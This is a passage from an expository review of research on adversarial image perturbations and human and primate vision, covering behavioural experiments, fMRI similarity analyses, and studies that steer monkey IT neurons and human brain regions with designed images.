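People can usually detect much smaller changes when they look for them. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* asked 330 people whether pictures of birds had been perturbed. They did poorly at the smallest budgets but recognised more than 80% of the perturbed pictures at a budget of 8 levels (a length of at most 12). These participants had seen examples and were looking for alterations. Someone who sees a picture for 200 milliseconds without that warning may take an alteration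 that looks like fur for part of the scene. Gaziv and colleagues asked only for the category, so their data do not show how many participants noticed anything unusual. A side-by-side comparison with the original would very likely reveal most of the changes.

### A fooled person or a new picture

Gaziv and colleagues count an answer as an error if it differs from the original photograph's label, which assumes that the altered picture still shows the original animal. Participants showed no sign of returning to the original label, even at 800 milliseconds, the longest display tested. This fits better with the alteration having changed what the picture shows than with participants making mistakes because they were hurried.

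*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) adopts the first view outright. The researchers began with a highly resistant classifier of small CIFAR-10 pictures, which got 73.7% right when an attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, then labelled the 2,629 altered pictures that the classifier had got wrong. The three people scored about 25 points lower on these than on the unaltered versions. The researchers judged 727 of the altered pictures "invalid" because the original object was no longer recognisable. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people made the same mistake as the classifier, often because the picture showed a clear example of the wrong category. The researchers removed the invalid pictures from the test because they thought nobody should expect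 a classifier to get them right.

So one team describes a disruption of human perception and another describes a fault in the test images, based on much the same kind of result. Which description fits depends on how the true category is defined. People are wrong if it is the category of the original photograph, but many of these people are right if it is what careful observers see in the altered image. Limiting the pixel changes doesn't resolve this, because changes within the limit can still alter what people see. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, changes of at most 0.3 of the pixel range changed the label people gave an image 21% of the time, and changes of 0.4 did so 37% of the time.

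The second standard seems better for deciding whether a person has been fooled, and by that standard these experiments provide little evidence of fooling. They do show something surprising about human categories. Most people see a crab, a bird or a fish in images that differ from a photograph of a dog by less than a quarter of the usual distance between two photographs. Neither random noise nor blending produces such images, and ordinary photographs would not have revealed that they exist. This finding holds whether or not we say that people were fooled.

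Gaziv and colleagues' method comes much closer than any visual illusion to the general recipe that Wichmann and Geirhos require of a human adversarial image, but it needs too large a change to the image. When the change had a length of 4, roughly the budget in the banana example, people chose the target in fewer than 10% of their answers. The crocodile conjecture has not been refuted so far, although the two-way choice that Wichmann and Geirhos proposed would test it more directly.

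Blending is a weak comparison because it uses most of the budget on the background and on details that don't matter. A comparison with skilled illustrators is missing. With the same budget of 30, they might also turn a dog into a crab by darkening some outlines and fading others. If they succeeded, the network would be automating what an artist can do by hand. If they failed, there would be a stronger case that the network had learned something about human vision that people don't know about themselves. Researchers could also ask people to describe the pictures freely, without a time limit, and to say whether they can still find the dog.

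### Why standard networks had no targeted effect here

Gaziv and colleagues found no targeted effect from images altered using a standard network. Veerabadran and colleagues found a small but reliable bias in paired comparisons, using networks that had not been adversarially trained to match human vision. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ greatly in sensitivity.

Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of how much such a perturbation would change answers in the nine-way task. Suppose a photograph of a dog produces evidence for all nine categories, each amount varies with a standard deviation of 1, and the person picks the largest. To reproduce the 11.6% error rate on unaltered photographs, the evidence for "dog" must average about 2.8 standard deviations more than the evidence for each other animal. A perturbation that raises the evidence for "crab" by 0.25 would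 produce 57% target choices in a paired comparison, but it would raise "crab" answers in the nine-way task only from 1.5% to 2.4%. At the smallest budget, where people chose the target 52% of the time, "crab" answers would rise to 1.7%.

Reliably detecting the larger of these increases would take about 1,700 independent trials in a single condition, and detecting the smaller would take tens of thousands. Gaziv and colleagues divided their trials among several guide models and many budgets, so an effect of this size would be indistinguishable from zero on their graphs. By the same model, reaching 60% requires a shift of more than 3 standard deviations in favour of the target, which is at least twelve times as large.

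Veerabadran and colleagues' participants made few errors with single pictures, which supports this explanation. However, the guide models may also account for part of the difference. Veerabadran and colleagues designed each perturbation on six networks at once, which should help it transfer, while Gaziv and colleagues used one. Testing both sets of pictures in both tasks would separate the effect of the guide models from that of the task.

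### Images made to split two people

Gaziv and colleagues did not know which altered pictures would work on everyone and which only on some people. Some pictures had only two viewers, too few to tell. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, studied such individual differences with handwritten digits.

They generated new digits instead of altering existing ones, so their images have no original, no pixel budget and no correct answer. The generator was a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a picture over many small steps. At each step, the gradient of a loss steered the picture towards the boundary between two digits. For half of the images, the loss involved two classifiers:

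$$\mathcal{L} = H(p_1, q_1) + H(p_2, q_2)$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two classifiers' probabilities for the ten digits, $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the researchers' targets for them, and the cross-entropy $H$ is smallest when a classifier's probabilities match its target. If $q_1$ assigns all probability to "3" and $q_2$ assigns it all to "7", the resulting picture makes the classifiers confidently disagree. The other half of the pictures were made so that a single classifier gave two digits equal probability. The researchers excluded meaningless scribbles using another model, fitted to people's judgements of whether a picture was a digit.

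Wei and colleagues had 400 people each label about 500 images, then kept the 246 who had correctly named at least 70% of a few ordinary digits. That left 116,715 answers to 19,943 images. For close to 80% of the images, at least four fifths of the answers were one of the two intended digits. Some pairs were much easier to mix than others. More than 35% of the images aimed at 1 and 7, or at 4 and 9, divided people between the two digits, compared with fewer than 3% of those aimed at 1 and 8.

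The definition of a divided image is lenient. Each digit had to receive at least 10% of the answers, but an image had only about six answers on average, so one dissenting answer was enough. People could miss 30% of the ordinary digits and still be included, so some of the dissenting answers must have been careless.

The models fitted to single people offer better evidence of real differences between people. Wei and colleagues first trained classifiers on all participants' answers, which improved the classifiers' predictions by about 20 percentage points. They then trained a copy on each participant's own answers, which improved predictions of that person's other answers by about 5 more points. Each person had only about 95 test answers, so 5 points is about five answers, but 241 of the 246 participants showed a gain, which chance would not produce. The gains were smaller for generated pictures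 of the nine animal groups, about 4 points for the group model and 2 for the individual models.

The last experiment tried to make two chosen people disagree. Eighteen new participants came to the laboratory in six groups of three, which gave 18 pairs:

1. Each participant labelled 500 digits.
2. The researchers fitted a model to each person's answers.
3. For each pair, they generated about 180 images that one person's model read as one digit and the other person's model read as another.
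4. Both people labelled those images.

A trial was a success if the two people gave the two intended digits, one each, even if each gave the digit intended for the other. The success rate was about 3 percentage points higher than for the first-round images, and the rate of failures, in which somebody chose a third digit, was 4 points lower. Among successful trials, the share in which each person gave the digit intended for that person rose more, by about 12 points. Both increases were statistically reliable.

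The researchers had not tailored the first-round images to these pairs, so when an image divided two people, the split should have gone in the intended direction about half the time. A gain of 12 points would raise that to roughly 62%, so tailored images that divided two people would still have done so in the wrong direction nearly four times in ten. This is real but weak control over who sees what, and it applies to digits that the researchers had already made ambiguous. The experiment does not show that anyone can alter a clear photograph so that one chosen person sees a dog and another a crab.

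### Using the technique to help people learn

The algorithm can also strengthen the correct category. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), in *L-WISE*, a paper that shares two authors with Gaziv and colleagues' study, chose each perturbation to raise an adversarially trained network's score for the true label $y$:

$$\delta = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \Big( z_y(x+\delta) - \frac{\alpha}{C-1}\sum_{c \ne y} z_c(x+\delta) \Big)$$

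where $C$ is the number of categories. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 also lowers the scores of the other categories, and setting it to 0 leaves them out of account. In a test with 16 familiar kinds of animal, shown for 17 milliseconds, perturbations of length 20 raised people's accuracy from 75% to 84%. Three conventional ways of improving contrast and lighting had no significant effect, although they changed the pixels more.

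The same score, without any perturbation, predicted which photographs people would find hard. L-WISE combines the two uses. Beginners start with easy, strongly enhanced pictures, and over six blocks of training the pictures become harder and the enhancement fades from a length of 8 to nothing. The test at the end uses ordinary, unaltered pictures. Talbot and colleagues tried this with four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, and two kinds of colon tissue, with about 30 people in most groups. They also tested the parts of the method separately on the moths and skin lesions:

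| Training pictures | Moths: test accuracy | Moths: training time | Skin lesions: test accuracy | Skin lesions: training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 14.0 min | 38% | 13.5 min |
| Enhanced, strongest first | 58% | 11.8 min | 45% | 13.1 min |
| Enhanced, in mixed order | 53% | 15.1 min | 39% | 13.3 min |
| Easiest first | 49% | 13.9 min | 44% | 11.5 min |
| Easier on average, in mixed order | 58% | 12.6 min | 45% | 11.0 min |
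| Full method | 60% | 11.1 min | 47% | 10.5 min |

Guessing would score 25% on both tasks. Talbot and colleagues report improvements of 33% to 72% across the three tasks, but these figures measure how much the margin above guessing grew. For the moths, that margin grew from 22 percentage points to 35. Training on the same number of pictures took 20% to 23% less time, probably in part because people answer faster on easy pictures.

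The full method did not improve accuracy significantly more than enhancement alone or showing easier pictures. Its clearest advantage was that it was 5% or 6% faster than either. Someone who wanted only better test scores might therefore get most of the benefit by choosing easy pictures without altering them.

Enhancement alone is still informative about the perturbations. People who trained on enhanced moths did better on unenhanced ones, so the perturbations must have emphasised features that distinguish the species, such as the spots on one moth's wings. This resembles the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, with people as the learners, although here the labels were correct. The perturbations were also modest, since a perturbation of length 8 typically changes each value by about 5 levels.

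However, the network can exaggerate what it has learned. When large changes to the images were allowed, harmless moles all turned into similar smooth blobs, which makes the contrast with melanoma clear but hides how varied real moles are. Most of the skin images came from people with pale skin, and Talbot and colleagues warn that enhancement could teach doctors to expect melanoma to look the way it does on pale skin.

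## Brain recordings and images designed to drive chosen neurons

The experiments described so far measured what people reported. If a perturbation leaves their answers unchanged, it may have had no effect on the visual system, or it may have changed activity in visual areas without affecting the final decision. Brain recordings can help distinguish these possibilities. They have also made possible a different kind of attack, in which researchers choose a neuron instead of a category and search for the perturbation that makes that neuron fire.

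### Comparing images by the brain activity they produce

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, and each picture produces a pattern of responses across the voxels of a visual area. Researchers can't compare this pattern directly with a network's activity, because no voxel corresponds to any particular unit in the network. Representational similarity analysis gets around this by comparing the relationships between pictures. For each pair of pictures $i$ and $j$, the researcher correlates the two response patterns and subtracts the result from 1:

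$$d_{ij} = 1 - r_{ij}$$

A small $d_{ij}$ means that the two pictures produce similar activity. The researcher does the same for a layer of the network and then checks whether the pairs come in the same order. Here is an invented example with three pictures:

| Pair | Dissimilarity in a brain area | Dissimilarity in a network layer |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Dog and car | 0.8 | 0.6 |
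| Cat and car | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Both columns have the same order, so their rank correlation is 1, the highest possible value. Researchers can use the same method to compare a brain area's responses to original photographs with its responses to altered versions.

Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019) used it in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks and humans* to test whether the brain represents adversarial noise differently from random noise. Fourteen people looked at 48 pictures of human faces, animal faces, natural objects and manufactured objects. Each picture had four versions: one unaltered, one with random noise, and two with perturbations from different attacks that made a network classify the picture as a gibbon. The researchers matched the strength of the random noise to that of the perturbations by eye. Participants saw each picture for 300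 milliseconds and pressed a button if it was in the same class, animate or inanimate, as the previous one.

Average accuracy was between 96.6% and 99.2% for all four versions, with no significant differences. But this task was unlikely to reveal a bias towards "gibbon". Half of the pictures were faces, and a participant who mistook a face for a gibbon would still have correctly classified it as animate. The other half were objects, so the bias would have shown up only if the perturbation made someone mistake an object for an animal.

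The brain data did differ between versions. With one attack, the dissimilarities in all six visual areas correlated with the network's dissimilarities for unaltered pictures. The correlation appeared in three areas with the other attack and in none with random noise. Han and colleagues suggested that early visual areas represent adversarial noise distinctively and that a later stage corrects for it, so people never notice.

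That conclusion is doubtful, because the brain's responses to the unaltered pictures did not correlate with the network's either. Networks have repeatedly predicted brain activity for ordinary photographs in other studies, so a measurement that does not show this relationship is probably too noisy to support finer distinctions. The dissimilarities for unaltered pictures correlated slightly negatively with those for all three altered versions, which is odd for pictures that people categorised equally well. Participants saw each version of a picture only twice. Each scanning run contained only one version, so tiredness or head movement during a run could have produced differences between versions. Han and colleagues acknowledged that weak signals made it hard to tell whether the brain's responses to unaltered pictures differed more from its responses to one type of noise than to another.

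*Dissociable neural representations of adversarially perturbed images in convolutional neural networks and the human brain* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2018) used more data from fewer people. Its three participants, one of them an author, saw each picture ten times while being scanned. The researchers started with 40 photographs that AlexNet, an early convolutional network, classified correctly with more than 99% confidence. For each photograph, they made two more pictures. One was a subtly perturbed copy that AlexNet confidently misclassified. The other looked like meaningless noise to people, but AlexNet put it in the same category as the photograph.

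The researchers examined five visual areas, from V1 to the lateral occipital cortex. In all five, the brain's representations of the perturbed copies were much more similar to those of the original photographs than its representations of the noise-like pictures were. The researchers also used only the original photographs to fit models that predicted voxel responses from AlexNet's activity. Of 120 such models, 113 also predicted responses to the perturbed copies better than chance, but only 9 did so for the noise-like pictures.

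The perturbations may still have affected the brain, because the similarity analysis can miss a perturbation that changes the final answer, in a brain as well as in a network. Zhang and colleagues ran the same analysis on AlexNet, which the perturbations did fool. In its first seven layers, the noise-like pictures were never closer to the originals than the perturbed copies were. They were closer only in the output layer, so an analysis of the first seven layers alone could have suggested that AlexNet was immune.

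The analysis also compares pictures only with one another. If a perturbation moved the brain's response to every picture in the same direction, the differences between pictures could stay almost the same. This could have happened in the study by Han and colleagues, where every perturbation had the same target. A more direct test would be to train a classifier to recognise the brain's response to real gibbons, then check whether the perturbed pictures moved activity towards that response more than pictures with a flipped perturbation of the same strength did.

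### What fMRI misses

An effect that is large for single neurons can almost disappear in fMRI, because each voxel averages over many neurons. Han and colleagues used voxels 3 mm wide. The electrodes in the monkey experiments described below are 0.4 mm apart, so about 56 of them would fit in the same area of cortex. If a perturbation raised activity at one of those sites by 2.7 standard deviations and left the other 55 unchanged, the average would rise by only about 0.05 standard deviations.

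Blood oxygen also changes over several seconds, while visual processing in a recognition task takes less than 200 milliseconds, so fMRI combines the first signals that pass up the ventral stream with the feedback that follows. If feedback corrected the effect of a perturbation, the scanner would record a mixture of the error and the correction.

Electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records magnetic fields around the head, can track brain activity millisecond by millisecond. Researchers could use either to compare responses to a perturbed picture and a flipped control. If a difference appeared early and then faded, this would support the idea that feedback corrects the error. If no difference appeared, the eye or the earliest visual areas might have filtered out the perturbation, although the sensors could also miss a weak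 or scattered signal. A difference that lasted until the person responded would suggest that it had little influence on the decision.

EEG and MEG locate activity less precisely than fMRI does. To measure both when and where an effect occurs at the scale of single neurons, researchers usually have to put electrodes into the brain, and most of this work is done in macaques.

### Changing a face for monkey neurons and human observers

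In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) altered pictures of human faces, monkey faces and noise patterns so that viewers would put them in a different category chosen in advance. For example, they might alter a human face to look like a monkey's. They then recorded how neurons in face-selective areas of two monkeys' brains responded to the altered pictures, and measured how people categorised them.

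Several of their methods changed both the neural responses and people's answers, using much smaller image changes than untargeted noise required. Images designed in the usual way, to fool networks, were ineffective. This agrees with the behavioural experiments, in which perturbations from standard networks had little effect on what people reported seeing in single images.

The study is useful because it links neurons to categorisation, but its neural data came from monkeys and its behavioural data from people, so it can't show that the altered activity caused the altered answers. The image changes were also clearly visible, with L2 lengths of 21 to 43, according to Guo, Lee and colleagues, who were planning a test with smaller changes. Changes that large might have turned each picture into a picture of something else.

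### How sensitive single IT sites are

In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) studied changes with lengths of 1 to 10. They asked how far the worst perturbation within a budget could move the response of a single site in IT, the last stage of the ventral stream. (A "site" is the tip of an electrode, which usually picks up several neighbouring neurons.) For site $i$ and image $x$, with $r_i$ as the firing rate, they defined its sensitivity as

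$$s_i(x, \epsilon) = \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \big| r_i(x) - r_i(x+\delta) \big|$$

They averaged this over many images and divided by the standard deviation of the site's responses to ordinary photographs. The result is dimensionless, so they could compare a site in the brain with a unit in a network.

Nobody can compute this maximum directly for a brain, so they approached it over six days with one monkey and 21 sites:

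1. They connected an adversarially trained network to 21 outputs, one for each site, with random weights.
2. They used projected gradient descent on this model to design a perturbation for each site and image.
3. They showed the monkey the original and perturbed pictures for 100 milliseconds each and counted spikes from 70 to 170 milliseconds after each picture appeared.
4. They retrained the model on the responses and designed new perturbations for the next day, using new photographs.

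The perturbations became more effective as the model improved. For perturbations of length 1, the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth. Random noise and blending with another photograph had much smaller effects, which may be why earlier studies missed this sensitivity.

Units in a standard network were about ten times as sensitive as the IT sites, but units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the sites. The comparison likely understates the brain's sensitivity, because the attack had direct access to the networks but relied on an imperfect model of the monkey's brain.

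The perturbations could also reverse a site's preferences. One site responded weakly to dogs, but a perturbation with a length of about 2.5 made it respond to a picture of a dog as strongly as to the pictures it preferred. At a length of 10, altered pictures from non-preferred categories drove 17 sites to an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their preferred categories. The altered pictures usually did not look like the preferred categories. A neuron that responds to faces in ordinary photographs can therefore fire strongly in response to a picture that doesn't look like a face, so its firing alone is an unreliable guide to what the animal is seeing.

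The table compares these results with those from people in other experiments, treating every picture as 224 by 224 pixels.

| L2 length | Change per value if spread evenly | Single IT sites in a monkey | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 levels | Responses measurably change | Notice a difference in 51% of judgements, where guessing gives 50% |
| 3 | 2 levels | | Choose the target 52% of the time in a paired comparison |
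| 4 | 2.6 levels | On average, responses to non-preferred pictures match those to preferred ones | |
| 9 | 6 levels | | Choose the target 10% of the time among nine animals |
| 10 | 6.6 levels | Responses exceed those to preferred pictures by more than 40% | |

The 51% figure is the accuracy of 50 online participants who saw two pictures in quick succession and judged whether they were identical. Their 97.4% accuracy when the pictures were obviously different shows that they were paying attention. The test shows that perturbations of length 1 are close to invisible in brief displays. It doesn't show this for lengths of 4 or 10, and someone looking for changes of the larger size would probably notice many of them.

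Guo and colleagues find it paradoxical that human and monkey vision seems robust when the neurons that support it do not. They suggest that object recognition may be less robust than people assume, or that some mechanism in IT or beyond it corrects the neurons' errors.

The paradox arises partly from measuring one site at a time. Suppose the brain judges whether a picture shows a dog by adding the responses of 1,000 sites, which vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 32. A perturbation that moves one site by 3 standard deviations shifts the judgement by only 3/32, or about 0.09 standard deviations. This is well within the noise, so the brain needs no special mechanism to correct it. But a perturbation that moved every site by only 0.1 in the right direction would add 100 to the sum and shift the judgement by more than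 3 standard deviations. The results for single sites therefore don't show how easily a small perturbation can push many sites in the same direction at once.

Comparisons with artificial networks provide some evidence that sensitivity at single sites does not determine behaviour. Units in adversarially trained networks are no more sensitive than IT sites. Yet in the nine-animal experiments, people's answers changed only with perturbations about twice as large as those needed to change the answers of a second adversarially trained network. The difference in behaviour may therefore lie in how the responses combine, or in how later stages use them.

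### Moving several sites along a chosen direction

Early work on controlling neurons used images that did not have to stay close to any photograph. In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used a network to generate images that pushed the activity of chosen sites in V4, an earlier area of the ventral stream, beyond the levels that natural pictures produced. The results showed that a network could be accurate enough to control neurons, but provided little evidence about small perturbations.

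In 2025, Gaziv and colleagues combined this kind of control with perturbations of ordinary photographs. They wanted to raise activity at some IT sites without changing it at neighbouring ones. They ran six two-day experiments on three monkeys, usually with about ten sites that responded consistently to repeated showings of the same picture.

On the first day, the monkey looked at 10,000 to 11,000 photographs, twice each, while the researchers recorded its responses. Overnight, they fitted the last part of an adversarially trained network to the ten or so sites. The fitted models' predictions for new photographs had average correlations of 0.65 to 0.79 with the responses, after correction for recording noise. The researchers then used the fitted models to design perturbations for about 50 new photographs. On the second day, they showed the original and perturbed versions in random order, typically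 about 40 times each, and compared the responses.

They treated the activity of $n$ sites as a point in an $n$-dimensional space and chose a direction $\hat u$ in which to move it. To raise only the first site, for example, $\hat u$ would be 1 for that site and 0 for the others. If a perturbation $\delta$ changes the model's predicted activity by $\Delta$, the movement along the chosen direction is $\Delta \cdot \hat u$. Everything else is a side effect. The algorithm looked for the perturbation that minimised

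$$\Big(1 - \frac{\Delta \cdot \hat u}{t}\Big)^2 + \lambda \max\!\Big(0,\; \frac{\|\Delta - (\Delta\cdot\hat u)\,\hat u\|}{\sqrt{n-1}} - b\Big)$$

The first term rewards movement along the chosen direction. The researchers set $t$ to 1,000, far beyond any achievable value, so that more movement always improved the score. The second term is zero while the side effects stay below a limit $b$, which was between 0.1 and 0.5 standard deviations. Above that limit, the penalty rises steeply because $\lambda$ is a million. The formula limits side effects on the neurons but sets no pixel budget.

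Before making these calculations, the researchers rescaled the responses so that one unit equals one standard deviation of normal activity, and removed correlations between sites. About four standard deviations cover nearly the whole range of responses to ordinary pictures.

### How precise the control was

On average, perturbations moved activity by 2.7 standard deviations along the chosen direction, more than half of the normal range. For single pictures, this intended change was 2.6 times as large as the side effects. The ratio rose to 4.9 when the researchers first averaged the changes over many pictures, because the side effects varied in direction from picture to picture and partly cancelled out. The higher figure would matter if later brain areas combine information over a second or two.

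These ratios can make the side effect look too small, because dividing by $\sqrt{n-1}$ gives an average per direction. With ten sites and a ratio of 2.6 to 1, activity moves by 2.7 in the chosen direction and typically by about 1.04 in each of the other nine. The total movement away from the chosen direction is $1.04 \times \sqrt{9}$, or about 3.1, which is slightly more than the intended movement. After averaging over pictures, this total falls to about 1.7. The perturbations therefore disturb the other sites too, but they are still far more selective than a random change, which would have a ratio of about 1 to 1.

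Some single sites responded much more strongly. In one experiment on seven sites, the researchers targeted three of them in turn:

| Target | Range for original pictures (spikes per second) | Average for perturbed pictures (spikes per second) | Increase (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 54–294 | 514 | 5.4 |
| Site 2 | 78–223 | 252 | 3.8 |
| Site 3 | 27–164 | 152 | 3.5 |

The average response at the first two sites was higher than any response the original pictures had produced. Each site's activity rose strongly only when that site was the target.

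The model overpredicted both the size of the effect and its precision. Its average predictions ranged from about 4 to 10 standard deviations, depending on the direction. It was better at ranking directions by how easily the activity would move along them. In three of the four experiments behind the average of 2.7, the researchers used this ranking to choose which directions to test, taking the eight with the highest predictions and the two with the lowest, so the average might be smaller for directions chosen at random.

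Part of the overprediction comes from fitting a model to limited data. Gaziv and colleagues tested this by replacing the monkey with units from the network itself, so the model had the right structure by design. Even with as many training pictures as ImageNet has, the ratio of intended to unintended movement was five times lower than predicted. As with transfer between networks, an attack can exploit quirks of the model it was designed on. Differences between individual monkeys, or between the network and any monkey's visual system, could add to the error.

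### A test closer to natural viewing

Animals normally move their eyes several times a second, so the picture that reaches the brain keeps changing. To imitate this, Gaziv and colleagues photographed 12 scenes with a phone and cut eight pieces from each photo. They showed the monkey the pieces one after another, each for about 180 milliseconds, with 20-millisecond gaps.

The researchers chose the MIT logo as their target because it would be easy to recognise in the results. They divided it into 11 columns and treated each as a pattern of activity across six sites. For every column, they perturbed all eight pieces of each scene. When they plotted the average changes in activity side by side, the logo was recognisable. Activity moved by 2.9 standard deviations along the chosen directions, compared with 3.2 under the usual laboratory conditions in the same analysis.

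This is good evidence that the method does not depend on showing unrelated photographs in random order. It is less convincing as a test of natural vision, because the monkey kept its eyes still while the pictures changed and the researchers had calculated every perturbation in advance. In real viewing, a device would have to predict or detect where the animal was looking and compute a new perturbation within a fraction of a second. A single fixed pattern, like a tint on a pair of glasses, would not be enough. The researchers searched for one pattern that worked on every picture, but the model predicted that it would have no effect.

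### Whether the monkeys saw anything different

Gaziv and colleagues did not measure perception. The monkeys received water for keeping their eyes on a dot and never had to report what they saw. The researchers describe the perturbations as nearly imperceptible, but this description is based on their own inspection of the pictures. They propose testing perception in future work.

The results are therefore compatible with very different experiences. The monkey might have seen the original scene throughout, because ten sites are a tiny sample of the roughly 10 million neurons in IT, and Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many patterns of IT activity may correspond to the same percept. Or the picture might have looked different in a way that nobody tested. Earlier experiments suggest this is possible, since images made with similar guide models changed what people reported, but those perturbations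 were designed to change a category, not the activity of a few neurons.

Artificially activating neurons in IT biases what monkeys report, so changes in IT can affect behaviour. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025), researchers used a network to help choose where to pass a small current into the IT of two macaques and which pictures to show at the same time. The monkeys' behaviour correlated with the network's predictions in one experiment and shifted under stimulation in another. The recordings deteriorated before the researchers could find out whether better guidance would produce larger effects. Electrical current also activates whole clusters of neurons, so its effects may not carry over to perturbations that leave a site's neighbours unaffected.

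To connect neural activity to behaviour, an experiment would have to record from a monkey while it performs a task. One image perturbation could move IT activity towards the pattern for "dog", and another could move it equally far in a direction unrelated to any category. If only the first changed the monkey's choices, the direction of the change in activity would matter, not just its size. If neither did, later stages of processing might not respond to the change, or the recorded sites might be too few to influence the decision.

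Guo and colleagues and Gaziv and colleagues both counted spikes only until 170 milliseconds after a picture appeared, which is early enough to miss much of the feedback that might correct an error. Keeping the picture on the screen for longer while recording from the same electrodes could show whether the effect lasts.

### Adversarially trained networks control neurons better

A network can correctly predict a neuron's responses to ordinary photographs using features the neuron doesn't respond to. If fur and faces tend to appear together, a model that detects fur may predict the activity of a neuron that responds to the shape of a face. The mistake becomes visible only when someone follows the model's prediction by adding fur to a picture and the neuron doesn't respond.

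Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*. They recorded from face-selective parts of IT in two macaques and fitted two versions of ResNet-50, one with standard training and one with adversarial training, to the responses to 800 photographs. The two versions predicted responses to new photographs about equally well.

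The researchers then chose the five most reliable sites in each monkey and ten starting photographs. They used each model to turn each photograph into a series of 11 pictures that should produce steadily rising activity. The next day, they checked whether the activity rose as predicted.

| Guide model | Correlation between predicted and measured activity, first monkey | Second monkey |
|---|---|---|
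| Adversarially trained | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Standard | 0.47 | 0.31 |

In the first monkey, predictions from the adversarially trained network explained roughly 73% of the variation in activity, compared with about 22% for the standard network. Pictures made with the adversarially trained network tended to strengthen whole contours of faces, while those made with the standard network changed local textures such as hair and fur. The researchers also made pictures for which one network predicted strong activity and the other weak activity. For these pictures, only the adversarially trained network's predictions correlated positively with the recorded activity.

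This helps explain why adversarially trained guide models have a much greater effect on what people report. Their perturbations appear to change features that neurons in IT respond to. The evidence comes from ten sites in face-selective areas and a single network design, so the finding might not hold for other objects or network designs.

A larger project is testing that. According to the conference abstract *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025), its design includes five macaques, recordings from V3, V4 and the front part of IT, and ten networks, including vision transformers and adversarially trained models. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) report in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* that this work confirmed the main point, that a model may predict neural responses well and still control them poorly.

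That finding affects how researchers should read earlier comparisons between networks and brains. Yamins and colleagues, for example, judged networks by how well they predicted responses to a fixed set of images. Researchers can't tell from such a score whether a network relies on the same features as the neurons or on others that happen to accompany them. The finding is also another reason to be cautious about null results, because a perturbation may fail if the guide model relied on the wrong features, even if the model had an excellent score. Other researchers have tried to reduce the mismatch by training networks on neural data.

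### Designing images for regions of the human brain

Researchers can't normally put electrode arrays into healthy people, but they can use fMRI to design images for whole brain regions. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) did this in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*. Using fMRI recordings of people watching two hours of short film clips, they fitted a model that predicted each voxel's response from the activity of a network trained to classify photographs. They then adjusted a plain grey image over 2,500 steps to raise the predicted response of one region relative to four others.

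The images for the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces, contained eyes and mouths. Those for the retrosplenial complex, which responds to places, looked like scenes. Two people then viewed the images in a scanner. In each person, four of the five regions responded most to the images designed for that region. The difference was statistically significant for three regions in one person and one region in the other. Images designed from the average of four people's models also had the intended effect in four other people, and the effect was significant in three regions.

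The algorithm could produce any image instead of making limited pixel changes to an existing photograph, so these images are not adversarial perturbations. If an image designed for a face region contains a face, the region's response is unsurprising, because an ordinary portrait would also activate it. The result shows that the model identified what each region responds to, but not that it found a hidden way to influence the brain.

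In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) compared designed images with ordinary photographs. They targeted the amygdala, which lies deep in the brain, plays an important role in emotion and is not mainly visual. They used models fitted to eight people to select photographs with high, low and near-zero predicted responses. Starting from the near-zero photographs, they used a generator to make new images with higher or lower predicted responses. Six new participants saw 65 images of each of the five kinds in a scanner.

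The images designed to raise amygdala activity produced more of it than the near-zero photographs did. Most showed faces with strong expressions, such as open mouths and visible teeth. The images designed to lower activity mostly showed buildings and vehicles, and their effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.088). Neither kind differed significantly from the best natural photographs, so choosing photographs from a large collection could have activated the amygdala about as well.

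The designed images also affected many other brain regions. They produced significantly different responses from natural photographs selected for the same purpose in 78 of 378 regions when the aim was to raise amygdala activity, and in 84 when the aim was to lower it. The researchers had not tried to keep activity in other regions unchanged, whereas Gaziv and colleagues had tried to do so for neighbouring sites in monkeys.

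In people, designed images have activated chosen regions by showing something those regions are known to respond to, whereas in monkeys, small perturbations have changed the activity of chosen neurons while the picture still appeared to show the same thing. A direct test in people would keep a photograph's content fixed, limit the size of the perturbation, and compare the perturbation with a flipped control in the scanner. Participants could also say what they saw and whether two versions looked different, which would provide the perceptual reports that the monkey experiments lack.

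## Images built to make people and models disagree

Perturbations designed on adversarially trained networks can change what people report and how neurons in IT respond. People and these networks must therefore be sensitive to some of the same features, but they could still sort images into different categories. For example, suppose a person and a network both tell dogs from crabs by scoring a picture's outline and texture, with positive scores for crab-like features, and answer "crab" if the total is above zero. The person counts the outline score twice in the total, while the network counts the texture score twice.

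| Picture | Outline | Texture | Network's total | Person's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | −1 | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| Same photograph after an attack on the network | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A picture with the network's original total | 3 | −3 | −3 | 3 |

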